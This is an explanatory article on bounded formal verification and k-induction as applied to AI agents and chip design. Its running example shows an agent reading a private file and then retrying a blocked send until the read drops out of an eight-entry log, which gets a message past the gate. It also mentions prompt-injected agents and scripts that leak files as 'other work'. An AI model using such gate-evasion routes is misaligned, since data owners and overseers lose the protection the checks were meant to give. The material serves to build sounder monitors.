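# Bounded formal verification of AI agents: what a proof over a fixed number of steps guarantees, and when it extends to longer runs

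## What a proof over a fixed number of steps says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system obeys a written rule. Chip companies have used it on circuits since the 1990s, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. A bounded proof establishes only that the system cannot break the rule within a fixed number of steps, say 10 or 50, so the system might still break it later.

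An AI agent is a program that runs a learned model, now usually a large language model, in a loop. The model receives an observation (a user's request, a web page, the output of the last command) and chooses an action, and the result becomes its next observation. The loop runs until the model stops or hits a limit. Many actions are tool calls that change things outside the program, such as sending an email or moving money, and some of them can't be undone.

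### States, traces and rules

To prove anything about this loop, we first need to describe it mathematically, usually as a system of states and steps. A state records everything relevant about the system at one moment, and a step takes the system from one state to the next. A step is one clock cycle in a chip and one action in an agent. A trace is a sequence of states or actions that the system can go through. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for language-model agents, uses states that cover both the agent and its environment, with each action leading from one state to the next. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, 2026) builds a finite system of states and steps from a plan that a language model has written, and checks that system before any tool runs.

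*ProbGuard* treats the steps as random, which they are. A bounded proof of the kind discussed here depends only on which traces are possible in the model, not on how probable they are, so a violation that would occur once in a billion runs counts the same as one that would occur every day.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives exact definitions of two basic kinds of rules about traces. A rule is a safety property if every trace that breaks it contains a point after which no continuation can satisfy it. "The agent sends nothing after it has read a private file" is a safety property, because a message cannot be taken back once it is sent. A rule is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. "The agent eventually answers the user" is a liveness property, because even after a thousand silent steps the agent could still answer on the next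 one. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any rule about single traces can be split into these two parts. Agents need both kinds, and *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) includes them among the categories of the 30 properties it defines for agents.

The distinction matters because a bounded proof covers only finite traces. According to *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023), any violation of a safety property can be shown by some finite part of a run, but no finite part is enough to show that a liveness property is violated. Bounded proofs are therefore naturally suited to safety properties. However, as the newsletter Computer Things notes in explaining why software also needs liveness properties, a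 system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a safety proof is no evidence that the agent is useful.

### Writing k steps as one formula

A bounded proof rules out a violation in every trace of up to k steps that the model allows, including traces that no tester would think to try. Testing that finds no violation shows only that the runs tested had none, and perhaps supports a statistical claim about similar runs.

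The standard way to get such a proof automatically is bounded model checking, which Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced in 1999 in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Model checking, an older technique, takes a finite model of a system and a rule, and either confirms the rule or produces a counterexample, a trace that breaks it. The tools of the 1990s stored sets of states as compact graphs called binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which could outgrow the computer's memory. Biere and colleagues instead wrote k steps of the system as a single logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for values of true/false variables that make a formula true. In one of their first experiments, on a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, a BDD-based checker exceeded a gigabyte of memory on the ninth output bit. A SAT solver checked the same bit in 29 seconds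 using 3 megabytes.

The formula needs three ingredients. I(s) is true if s is a state in which the system can start. T(s, s′) is true if one step can lead from s to s′. B(s) is true if, in state s, the bad thing has happened. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the formula for a bound of k steps is

> I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ B(s₁) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

The formula contains k copies of T, one for each step, and its unknowns are the states s₀ to sₖ. Any values that make it true describe a sequence that starts in an allowed initial state, takes only permitted steps, and includes at least one bad state.

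If the solver finds such values, the formula is satisfiable, and the values give a counterexample that an engineer can read state by state. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the formula is unsatisfiable. This result is the bounded proof, and it means that the model contains no trace of k or fewer steps that breaks the rule. The solver can also run out of time or memory, which leaves the question unanswered for that k.

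*Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003), a later survey of the method, works through a case small enough to do by hand. Two processes share a resource and must never use it at the same time. The state has two bits, one per process, and a bit is 1 when its process is using the resource. The system starts in 00, and the bad state is 11. The example includes a deliberate fault, a step from 10 to 11. With k = 2, the solver can satisfy the formula with the states 00, 10, 11, which is the run that exposes the fault.

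In practice, engineers start with a small k and raise it by one each time the formula is unsatisfiable. The first satisfiable formula gives a shortest counterexample, because the previous round ruled out everything shorter. An engineer who started at k = 50 might get a correct trace with the fault at step 37 among irrelevant actions. Short counterexamples are easier to understand, and Biere and colleagues counted this among the method's main advantages in 1999.

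### A gate with an eight-action log

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Suppose an agent must follow this rule for private files. At each step, it can read a private file, send a message, or do other work. A gate on the send tool keeps a log of the last 8 actions the agent attempted, including blocked sends, and blocks a send if the log contains a read.

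Ten true/false variables are enough to represent the state. Eight hold the log, newest entry first, and each is true if that attempt was a read. The ninth is true if the agent has ever read a private file. The tenth is B, which is true if a message has gone out after a read. All ten start false. T lets the agent pick any of the three actions, then shifts the log by one place, dropping the oldest entry and adding the new one. A message goes out only if all eight log entries are false.

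For k = 9 the formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose the agent sends a message at step 9 after a read. The gate allowed the send, so the log contained no read. At that point the log covered all the earlier steps, 1 to 8, so the agent had not read anything, a contradiction. The same argument applies to a send before step 9, when the log has fewer earlier steps to cover. The rule therefore holds for all runs of up to 9 actions.

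For k = 10 the solver finds values:

| Step | Attempted action | Steps in the log | Gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | read private file | none | does not apply |
| 2 to 9 | other work | every earlier step, including the read | would block a send |
| 10 | send message | steps 2 to 9, no read among them | lets the message out |

By step 10 the log no longer includes the read. Of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 action sequences of length 10, 256 break the rule this way, since each of the eight actions in the middle can be either other work or a refused send (2⁸ = 256). A tester who drew sequences uniformly at random would hit one about once in 231 tries, and 100 such tests would miss the fault about 65% of the time. No number of nine-action tests would find it.

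Real agents don't act uniformly at random, and one of the 256 sequences looks quite natural. In it, the agent reads the file, tries to send, is refused, and keeps retrying. After eight refusals the log contains only the agent's refused attempts, so the ninth attempt goes through.

A solver is unnecessary for nine actions because a laptop can check all 3⁹ = 19,683 sequences in an instant. With 50 actions there are 3⁵⁰ sequences, about 7 × 10²³, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need some 23 million years. The formula for k = 50 has only about 600 variables (ten for each state and two to encode each action). Each added step triples the number of sequences but increases the size of the formula by only a fixed amount.

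A small formula can still be hard to solve. SAT solvers get their speed from ruling out many cases at once. The solver guesses a value, derives everything that follows from it, and on reaching a contradiction backs up and records a new constraint to avoid repeating the mistake. In the gate example, the guess "a forbidden message goes out at step 9" leads to a contradiction after a handful of deductions, which rules out all 6,561 sequences that end in a send at that step. Other formulas may not be this easy. According to the 2003 survey by Biere and colleagues, the method still relies on an exponential procedure, and solvers at the time usually could not reach faults deeper than about 80 clock cycles in typical chip designs. The gate example is also small enough not to need a formula, since its ten variables allow at most 1,024 states and a program could visit them all. The formula becomes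 useful when a state has hundreds of variables.

### What the guarantee depends on

The nine-action proof is correct, and brute force confirms it. But whether a real agent behind a real gate keeps the rule for nine actions also depends on the model of the agent, the environment model (the assumptions about how tools and inputs respond), the property as written, what counts as one step, and the step bound k. Any of these can be wrong even if the proof has no errors.

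The agent model allows any of the three actions at any time, so the proof holds whatever learned model the agent uses, including one that an attacker has steered with text planted on a web page. This avoids a difficulty that Tuan and Sanyal (2026) raise in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, which is that model checking assumes well-defined transition functions and language-model agents have none. However, some counterexamples may be things the learned model would never do. The proof also depends on the list of actions matching what the agent can do. If the agent also has a command line, "other work" can include a script that opens the private file. The gate logs it as other work, and a message with the file's contents goes out at step 2. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the normal situation, because real agents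 write and run arbitrary scripts as they go, "making them impossible to model in advance".

The proof also depends on assumptions about the environment, such as that the log keeps its entries. If the logging service restarts after step 3 and comes back empty, the agent can read at step 1 and send at step 4, which breaks the rule. Tools can also fail because they are misconfigured. Tuan and Sanyal ran a money-laundering screening agent in shadow mode at a Vietnamese bank, and it missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list because a misconfigured rule stripped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. A proof that modelled that component as working correctly would not have caught the misses. The modelled environment can also be too restrictive. If the file server in the model refuses every read, the formula is unsatisfiable for every k, and the result looks like a proof that the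 agent follows the rule, even though no run in the model includes a successful read that would test it.

The rule may also fail to capture what people wanted from it. Schneider points out that his rule captures its intent only if "send" covers every way of sending, and that some ways may be buried deep in the system. An agent that fetches a web page and puts the file's text into the address has sent a message, yet the model counts this as other work. Sometimes no rule of this form can express the intent, for example that outsiders learn nothing about the file. An outsider who notices that the agent's regular status messages have stopped may already have learned something. Whether information leaked depends on what the agent would have done in other runs, and Schneider's paper explains that such a requirement is not a property of single traces. The 2003 survey says you can't know "if what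 you wrote fully captures what you meant". Using language models to translate intent into formal terms hasn't helped much so far. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

How much of a run a bounded proof covers depends on what counts as a step. Schneider notes that the steps a monitor watches can be as fine as single memory accesses or as coarse as whole method calls. Suppose the gate writes one log entry per file operation and the proof covers nine log entries, but the engineer reading it takes that to mean nine tool calls. The agent reads the private file, runs one script that performs eight harmless file operations, and then sends. The send is the tenth log entry, so the proof doesn't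 cover it, but it is only the third tool call, so the engineer wrongly believes it is covered.

Finally, the result depends on k, and in the example k = 9 is one action too short to reach the failure. The result at k = 9 doesn't reveal this, because the check gives the same answer for the gate that forgets as for a sound gate, which remembers any read permanently. The answers differ only from k = 10 on. For some systems, completeness thresholds or k-induction can extend a bounded result to runs of every length, and chip designers have working rules for when a bound is deep enough. An "unsatisfiable" result alone doesn't establish that the property holds for longer runs or that the bound is deep enough.

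### "Eventually" becomes "within k steps"

A check over finite traces cannot test "the agent eventually answers", so the engineer has to set a deadline, for example "the agent answers within 20 steps". The deadline makes the rule a safety property, because after 20 steps without an answer, no continuation can satisfy it. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed more generally that a response that must come eventually is a classic liveness property, while a response that must come within a certain time has many characteristics of safety.

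A deadline in steps also differs from one in seconds. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a limit on execution steps by halting the program, but can't enforce a limit in seconds this way because time keeps passing after the program halts. One step of an agent may be a file read that takes milliseconds or a job that runs for an hour, so a guarantee that something happens within 20 steps doesn't limit how long the user waits.

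With a deadline rule, an unsatisfiable formula settles the original liveness question, while a satisfiable one may not. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every run in the model answers within 20 steps, so every run eventually answers. In a finite model the converse also holds, according to the 2003 survey: if every run eventually reaches some desired state, then there is a number k such that every run reaches it within k steps. The converse can fail for more complicated rules. For example, an agent may wait as long as it likes, then edit a file once and never again. Every run eventually reaches a point after which no more editing happens, but no single k works for all runs, because the agent can always wait one step longer.

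If the formula is satisfiable, some run has produced no answer by step 20, but the answer might still come at step 21. To refute "eventually", the solver has to find a run without an answer that returns to an earlier state, because the system can then repeat that loop forever. Biere and colleagues included this loop condition in the method from the start. The gate model has a loop of length one: with an empty log and no read so far, one action of other work leads back to the same state, so the agent can work forever and never send a message. A model that keeps the agent's whole growing transcript in the state has no loops because no state recurs, so checking any finite number of steps k cannot distinguish a run that never answers from one that is about to.

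## When a short proof holds for runs of any length

The nine-action formula is unsatisfiable both for the gate with the eight-entry log, which fails at action 10, and for a gate that never fails. To turn a proof about k steps into a claim about every run, an engineer needs one more fact about the system. That fact could be that every state the system can reach occurs within k steps, that k good steps in a row are always followed by another good one, or that one stretch of a run always ends in a state from which a second proof covers the next stretch.

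### Completeness thresholds

A completeness threshold for a system and a rule is a number k such that, if no trace of k or fewer steps breaks the rule, no trace of any length does. Clarke, Kroening and colleagues (2005) point out in *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* that the smallest such threshold is not much help. It is 0 if the system keeps the rule and the length of the shortest counterexample if it doesn't, so finding it is at least as hard as finding out whether the system keeps the rule. A useful threshold has to come from some feature of the system that an engineer can work out without knowing whether the rule holds.

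For a rule that a bad state never occurs, that feature is the diameter, or "longest shortest path". This is the largest distance between any two reachable states, where distance is the smallest number of steps from one to the other. If the system can reach a bad state, the shortest route to it is no longer than the diameter, so a check up to the diameter will find it. Only routes that begin in a starting state matter, so it is enough to measure distances from there.

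The gate with the eight-entry log is small enough to do this by hand. Only the states where B is false matter here, because B is true once a forbidden message has gone out. The agent can reach any state whose log contains a read in at most eight actions, by making the right attempts in the right order. Reaching the state where the agent has read a file but the log contains no read takes nine actions, one to read the file and eight to push that read out of the log. With the starting state, that makes 257 states, all reachable within nine actions. The first forbidden message in any run is sent from one of these states, so if such a message is possible at all, one can be sent by action 10. Checking 10 actions is therefore enough for runs of any length.

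For this gate the check produces a counterexample. Suppose the engineer changes the gate to block a send whenever the "has ever read" variable is true, and keeps the log only for auditors. The log fills up as before, so the distances don't change. The formula for k = 10 is now unsatisfiable, and this time the result also covers a run of ten million actions.

(With the states where B is true included, the farthest state of the original gate is 18 actions away: ten to get the message out and eight more to fill the log. Clarke and colleagues mention that the threshold shrinks if one measures distances only inside the part of the system where the rule still holds. The name for this is the predicated diameter.)

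The diameter of a system with hundreds of variables can't be calculated by hand, and it is awkward to compute with a solver. To confirm that i steps are enough, the solver has to show that for every state the system can reach in i + 1 steps, there exists a path that gets there in i or fewer. A SAT solver can only determine whether values exist that make a formula true. In their 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues describe questions that combine "for every" and "there exists" in this way as hard to solve for realistic models. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that computing the exact diameter is hard in the worst case, but that there are practical ways to build an upper bound on it from the parts of a system.

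An engineer can fall back on the recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that never visits the same state twice. A shortest path never repeats a state, so the recurrence diameter is at least as large as the diameter and is also a safe threshold. And it takes only a plain existence question to find it:

> I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ∧ (the states s₀ to sᵢ all differ)

The solver tries i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If i is the first unsatisfiable value, the longest loop-free path has i − 1 steps.

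This bound is far too large for the gate. The original gate has 513 reachable states, and one path can visit them all in 512 steps, although ten steps were enough. The bound grows if the log records which of the three actions each attempt was, as an audit log normally would. There are then 3⁸ = 6,561 possible logs, and the agent can go through all of them without repeating one. We can show this with a diagram that has a point for each of the 2,187 possible sequences of seven attempts and an arrow for each possible log of eight, leading from its oldest seven attempts to its newest seven. Each point has three arrows coming in and three going out, and the arrows connect all the points, so by a theorem of Euler's some round trip uses every arrow exactly once. This is called a De Bruijn cycle. If the log starts out filled with "other work", the agent can follow the cycle for 6,560 steps without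 repeating a log, and therefore without repeating a state.

| Log entries | Earliest forbidden message | Loop-free path of at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | action 6 | 80 steps |
| 8 | action 10 | 6,560 steps |
| 20 | action 22 | 3,486,784,400 steps |

The formula for the recurrence diameter also becomes very large, because the simplest version compares every pair of states on the path. For 6,560 steps, that is over 21 million pairs. Clarke and colleagues reduced this by adding a circuit that sorts the states, so that only neighbours in the sorted order need comparing. On an artificial test, the sorted version was faster for paths longer than about 60 steps. They found no industrial circuit that was deep enough for sorting to be faster and still shallow enough for bounded model checking.

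Clarke and colleagues also analysed the worst-case running time of relying on thresholds. A system with n true/false variables can have up to 2ⁿ states, so the threshold can be exponential in n. The formula for that many steps has exponentially many variables, and solving it can take time exponential in the number of variables, which makes the procedure doubly exponential in n. Ordinary model checking is only singly exponential because it records the states it has visited, which a bounded check does not do. The paper illustrates the difference with a chain of diamonds, where the path forks and rejoins n times. A program that marks visited states passes through each one at most twice, while a bounded check may in the worst case consider all 2ⁿ routes. Clarke and colleagues tried to close the gap by making the solver record states, but the result was slower in practice than the ordinary method.

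These are worst cases, and real systems can be much easier to verify. Clarke and colleagues report that about 25% of the hardware components in one earlier study had a diameter below 20. They also write that counters are the main cause of exponentially long loop-free paths in circuits. This is discouraging for agents, whose states also tend to contain counters, such as steps taken, tokens spent and retries left.

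More complicated rules need other thresholds. For a simple liveness rule such as "the agent eventually answers", whose counterexamples end in a loop, the threshold is the recurrence diameter. Among rules that track a history, such as "after each read, no send until a person approves", Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues identify a large class whose thresholds are at most a fixed multiple of the recurrence diameter (*Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking*). The class includes most of the specifications in a classic textbook on the subject. Outside such classes, the threshold can grow exponentially with the recurrence diameter. In *On the Magnitude of Completeness Thresholds in Bounded Model Checking*, Bundala, Ouaknine and Worrell proved that for rules that a finite automaton can check on finite traces, the growth is always either linear or exponential. Deciding which applies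 to a given rule is itself a hard problem (PSPACE-complete).

Checking up to the diameter may not be enough for rules about totals. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* describes a system in which every state is one action away from every other, so the diameter is 1, but a two-action plan costs less than any one-action plan. A check up to the diameter would miss the cheapest plan. Likewise, for an agent with a spending limit, such a check is enough only if the state includes the running total, which is a counter.

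### k-induction

Induction avoids the need to know how far away the farthest state is. In 2000, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described how to do it with a solver. The method uses two formulas. The base case looks for a bad state among the first k states of a run:

> I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ₋₁))

The inductive step looks for k good states in a row followed by a bad one:

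> T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬B(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(sₖ₋₁) ∧ B(sₖ)

Here ¬ means "not". If both formulas are unsatisfiable, no run of any length contains a bad state. If one did, its first bad state couldn't be among the first k states, because of the base case. At least k good states would then come directly before it, and the inductive step rules that out. With k = 1 this is ordinary mathematical induction.

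The inductive step omits the initial-state condition I, so its first state s₀ can be any combination of values. Because s₀ can stand for any moment in a run, a formula about k steps can cover step one million. But s₀ can also be a state that no run ever produces, which is why induction often fails on rules that are true.

Take a repaired gate with no log. It has a flag F that goes on when the agent reads a private file and never goes off, and it blocks every send while F is on. The model has two more variables, R for "the agent has read a private file" and B for "a forbidden message has gone out". All three start false. The gate is plainly sound. But the inductive step with k = 1 is satisfiable:

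| | R (has read) | F (flag) | B (forbidden message out) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s₀ | true | false | false |
| s₁, after the agent sends | true | false | true |

In s₀ the flag is off even though a read has taken place. The real gate can't reach this state, but the formula doesn't exclude it. A larger k doesn't help, because the agent can stay in s₀ doing other work for as many steps as the formula requires, and then send.

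Sheeran and colleagues deal with this by requiring all the states in the inductive step to be different. The proof remains valid because any reachable bad state can be reached by a path without loops (cut out any loop and the rest of the path still works). The restriction also makes the method complete for finite systems. A finite system has a longest loop-free path, and once k exceeds its length, the inductive step has no counterexamples left. Gurfinkel and Ivrii note in *K-Induction without Unrolling* that without the restriction, there are true rules that k-induction cannot prove for any k. On the three-variable gate, the restricted proof succeeds at k = 2, because the impossible state can only be reached from itself and so no different state can come before it.

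Adding state that has nothing to do with the rule can undo this success. If the gate also has a 16-bit counter that goes up by one at every action and returns to 0 after 65,535, each action of other work leads to a new state. The agent can then pass through 65,536 different states in the impossible region before it sends, so the inductive step stays satisfiable until k = 65,537.

The better remedy is to prove more. Alongside "no forbidden message has gone out", the engineer claims "if a read took place, the flag is on", in symbols R → F. The claim holds at the start, where both are false. For the inductive step with k = 1, assume that it holds and that B is false, and go through the actions:

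- A read makes R and F both true, so the claim still holds.
- A send goes out only if F is false. Then R is false too, by the claim, so the message is not a forbidden one.
- Other work changes neither R nor F.

The proof covers runs of every length, and the counter does not affect it. A condition like this is an invariant, and adding one to make an induction succeed is called strengthening. In the 2003 survey, Biere and colleagues split such a proof into the base case, the inductive step and a check that the invariant implies the rule.

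Adding an invariant can't make a false rule provable. For the gate with the eight-entry log, the natural candidate is "if a read took place, the log contains it", which holds for the first eight actions but can fail after the ninth. When an inductive step fails, the engineer doesn't know at first whether the solver's counterexample starts from an impossible state or is the end of a real failure that takes more steps than the base case checked.

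The k needed in practice varies. Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, used the method of Sheeran and colleagues to compare circuit blocks with separately written descriptions of how they should behave. The paper counts depth from 0, which is ordinary induction, and its nine examples needed depths between 0 and 10. One of them was a 1,000-bit Johnson counter, a circuit that cycles through 2,000 of its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ conceivable states. A check up to the diameter would have to cover 1,999 steps, but induction succeeded at depth 2 in 44 seconds. An 11-bit counter with one pipeline stage (an extra register that delays the output) also needed depth 2. Adding a second and third stage raised the depth to 6 and then 10, and the time from 46 to 526 seconds. Time depends on more than depth, since an 11-bit counter that can load a new value at any moment took 49 minutes at depth 0.

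### Finding the invariant

The invariant is obvious for the flag gate, but finding one is usually the hard part for larger systems. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the software verifier of that name, calls loop invariants the key bottleneck for k-induction on programs with complex loops.

Some methods search for invariants automatically. Interpolation takes the solver's proof that a k-step formula is unsatisfiable, extracts a simpler condition that covers the states reachable so far, and repeats this until the condition stops growing. IC3 has the solver check single steps instead of a k-step formula. It collects small facts about the states reachable within one step, two steps and so on, until two neighbouring collections are identical and form an invariant.

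Clarke and colleagues note that, in the worst case, both k-induction and interpolation may finish only at the completeness threshold, after more work than simply checking up to it. But they also report that McMillan, who proposed interpolation for this purpose, found that it finished before the threshold in every example he tried.

Gurfinkel and Ivrii describe IC3 as the dominant solver-based method for unbounded proofs, but its strengths differ from those of k-induction, and it may be slow to prove a rule that k-induction proves with a small k. In one of their examples, a rule about a variable x depends on three others, a, b and c, all true at the start. The variable a stays true, while b is true only in the first two cycles. k-induction proves the rule with a small k. IC3 can use the fact that b is true, which is enough for the early steps but doesn't help afterwards, so it then has to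 search again one step deeper.

Researchers have also used language models to guess invariants. The solver checks every candidate, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a wrong proof. In the pipeline that *ESBMC* describes, the model receives the loop, the surrounding program and the rule, and proposes candidates. The verifier keeps those that pass the inductive check and returns the rest to the model for another attempt. *CIll* (2026) does something similar for hardware, starting from the failed induction steps. It tries IC3 first and switches to k-induction if IC3 runs out of time, partly because a failed k-induction gives a longer trace, which helps the model diagnose what went wrong.

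It isn't settled how much of this feedback helps. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) also has language models propose invariants for hardware, discards the obviously false ones with a bounded check to depth 30, and tests the rest with ordinary induction. Showing the models counterexamples to their failed suggestions made them perform worse, possibly because the feedback became so much longer. The bounded check is useful even though passing it doesn't prove that a candidate holds for longer runs, because it takes little compute and removes many candidates that fail within a few steps.

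Results of this kind can extend beyond finite systems. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) combines IC3 with a language model that suggests the small facts, and a separate proof checker confirmed that the resulting invariants hold for protocol instances of unbounded size. Language-model agents that called the verification tools themselves were slow and stopped too early, and the fixed procedure did better.

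### Joining proofs about separate segments

A long run often has natural parts, such as collecting information and then writing a report, and an engineer can write a separate proof for each part. Each proof shows that if the part begins in a state that meets a start condition, the agent keeps the rule throughout the part and ends it in a state that meets an end condition. If the end condition of one part implies the start condition of the next, the two proofs together show that the agent keeps the rule throughout both parts.

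The earlier gate with the eight-entry log can fail at action 10. Suppose the agent works in two phases. In the collecting phase, it takes up to 40 actions and has no tool that can open private files. In the reporting phase, it takes up to 9 actions and has every tool.

| Segment | Assumes at the start | Guarantees during the segment | Guarantees at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting, 40 actions | no read so far, log clear | no forbidden message | no read so far, log clear |
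| Reporting, 9 actions | no read so far, log clear | no forbidden message | no forbidden message so far |

The collecting phase's end condition is the reporting phase's start condition, so the two proofs together cover 49 actions. A single bounded check of the same gate, with every tool available from the beginning, fails at 10 actions. The longer coverage comes entirely from restricting the tools in the collecting phase. If the agent's instructions state that restriction but the surrounding software doesn't enforce it, the end condition is unsupported.

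If a second reporting phase of 9 actions follows, the same proof covers it only if no read has taken place, and the first reporting phase doesn't guarantee that. The three proofs, of 40, 9 and 9 actions, are each correct, but they can't be joined into a proof of 58 actions. A violation can actually occur, because the agent can read a private file at action 41, do other work from 42 to 49, and send at action 50 with a clear log.

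The engineer might try to repair the join by weakening the second reporting phase's assumption to allow any state the first could end in. The join then holds trivially, but the proof of the second phase fails at the phase's first action, because one of the states now allowed has a clear log after a read. The failed join points to a real violation here, but a join can also fail because the earlier segment's guarantee, though true, is too weak. To find out whether a stronger guarantee would make the join hold, the engineer has to try to prove more about how the earlier segment ends.

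If a segment's end condition implies its own start condition, the segment can follow itself any number of times, and a proof about one pass covers a run of any length. With the flag gate, "if a read took place, the flag is on" can serve as both conditions. This invariant has to hold only at segment boundaries. It may fail in the middle of a segment, for instance if the software opens the file one step before setting the flag, provided that no message can go out in between.

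Segments may also run side by side, as when two agents exchange messages. For a safety property, the proof for each agent can sometimes assume that the other agent is correct, provided that it relies only on what the other has done *so far*. Suppose each agent passes on no confidential text as long as it has received none, and neither holds any at the start. Then neither can be the first to pass some on, so neither ever does. This reasoning fails for a liveness property. If each proof shows only that its agent eventually answers provided that the other does, both proofs can be correct while both agents wait forever.

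When proofs rely on one another in this way, an error in one can undermine the others. Biere and colleagues make this point about circuits, where a bounded check on one module may supply an assumption for the proof of another. If the bound was too small and the check missed a counterexample, the whole proof can break. Similarly, a segment proof for up to 40 actions does not cover a collecting phase of 41, so something outside the agent has to stop the phase at 40.

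### Systems with infinitely many states

Thresholds based on the diameter need a finite system. If the flag gate keeps a log of every action forever, it has infinitely many states. For any k, some of them are more than k steps from the start, so the diameter gives no bound to check up to. An agent that keeps its whole transcript also has a state that grows without limit.

Any one safety property still has a threshold, because if the property fails, it fails after some finite number of steps. But in general nobody can compute that threshold. If a procedure could compute one for every infinite-state system, it would also let us decide whether any computer program ever stops. We could build a system that runs the program step by step, count stopping as a bad state, and check up to the threshold. Turing proved that no procedure can decide this for all programs. Similar questions can also be undecidable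 for agents driven by neural networks. A liveness property may have no threshold at all, because a state that keeps growing never recurs, so the solver has no loop to find.

Induction doesn't depend on the number of states. The argument for R → F covers the three possible actions, and it still holds if the log is endless. So an infinite system with a good invariant can be easier to verify than a large finite system without one.

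Researchers have found thresholds for some kinds of infinite system by other means. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, ask which input sizes a proof has to cover when a program's input can be of any size. Their example program sorts an array and then reads one fixed element, and the proof has to show that it never touches memory outside the array. A typical bounded proof would try all sizes below 10. They instead remove every part of the program that the array's size can't affect and work out, for each remaining memory access, what size of array would expose a mistake. With the constants in their example, if the program is safe for an array of two elements, it is safe for all arrays. An engineer can then use the saved computing time to check another input that has no available threshold, such as a list, up to length 15, say, instead of 10. The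 guarantee for the list, and therefore for the program as a whole, is still bounded.

Distributed algorithms, in which many computers have to agree on something although some may be faulty, give another example. The number of participants has no upper limit, and each number makes a different system. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) describes a procedure that tries candidate diameters in turn, using a solver to check each one. The procedure may never stop, but it did on the survey's benchmarks. The bounds it found there did not depend on the number of participants, so bounded model checking up to such a bound covers a system of four thousand computers as well as a system of four.

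Without a result of this kind, a clean check up to step k does not prove that step k + 1 is safe. Kroening and colleagues call the absence of a counterexample "inconclusive", since a real fault could still lie deeper. For example, the log gate first lets a forbidden message out at action n + 2 when its log has n entries, so for every k from 2 upwards, a gate with a log of k − 1 entries passes all checks up to k and fails at k + 1.

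People feel more confident after a deeper check, and they may have reason to. Reinhard and colleagues trace this confidence to the intuition that bugs tend to show up for small inputs, and warn that the intuition rests on no formal guarantee and can give "a false sense of correctness". It is a belief about the mistakes engineers make, and experience with past designs can support or undermine it. For the gate, it would be the belief that nobody builds very long logs. Raising k from 9 to 1,000 rules out every log of up to 998 entries, but a log of 999 entries still lets the message out at action 1,001.

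## How chip designers decide that a bounded proof is deep enough

Chip companies approve designs based on bounded proofs, often without an invariant or a completeness threshold. Their engineers estimate the required proof depth, which is the number of clock cycles a design needs to show all the behaviour that matters for a rule, and then try to extend the proof that far. *Sign-off with Bounded Formal Verification Proofs* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2014), written by staff of Samsung and Oski Technology, a company that verified chips for customers, sets out six steps for making this estimate and applies them to two real designs.

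### Sign-off

A chip team finishes its work at tapeout, when it sends the design to the factory. Mistakes cost more to fix as tapeout approaches, and far more after it. A chart by Kim and colleagues shows the cost of a bug rising from $100 during the design of a single block to $10 million once the finished silicon is back. Each department therefore has to sign off before tapeout, committing that its work has reached a measurable level of completeness. The functional verification department, which checks whether the design does what it should, commits that it has tested the design thoroughly and that more checking isn't worth the business the company would lose by delaying.

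Most verification departments rely on simulation. They run the design on many test inputs and track figures such as the number of open bugs and the share of the code the tests have exercised. Simulated runs are often orders of magnitude longer than the runs a bounded proof covers.

A proof can replace simulation for a block only if its rules cover everything the block does. A local rule, such as "a full queue never accepts another item", is usually easy to prove but covers little of the block's behaviour. An end-to-end rule compares the block's outputs with those of a reference model, a separately written description of the correct behaviour. *End-to-End Formal using Abstractions to Maximize Coverage* (Aggarwal, Chu and colleagues, 2011) gives two reasons why bounded checks of end-to-end rules often stop at a shallow depth. Almost all the logic in the block can affect the rule, which makes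 each step of the formula large. Large counters or long chains of logic also put some states very many steps from the start.

The running time then grows so fast with depth that the tool stops and reports "inconclusive", along with the number of cycles it has covered. Kim and colleagues write that engineers traditionally ignored these results. They argue that this wastes information, since each result is a bounded proof up to the depth reached.

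### Six steps to a required depth

Much of the method relies on cover properties. The engineer describes a legitimate situation, such as a full queue, and the solver searches for a trace that reaches it, rather than for a violation as in an ordinary bounded check. The shortest such trace shows the minimum number of cycles needed to reach that situation.

The engineer starts with latency, the time data takes to get from an input to an output. A proof shorter than this doesn't reach any output, so latency is the minimum depth. Initialisation, long packets and several streams of input add to it. An unexpectedly long latency may mean that the block accepts no input during its first cycles because it is setting itself up. In that case the engineer can start the proof from the state after the set-up.

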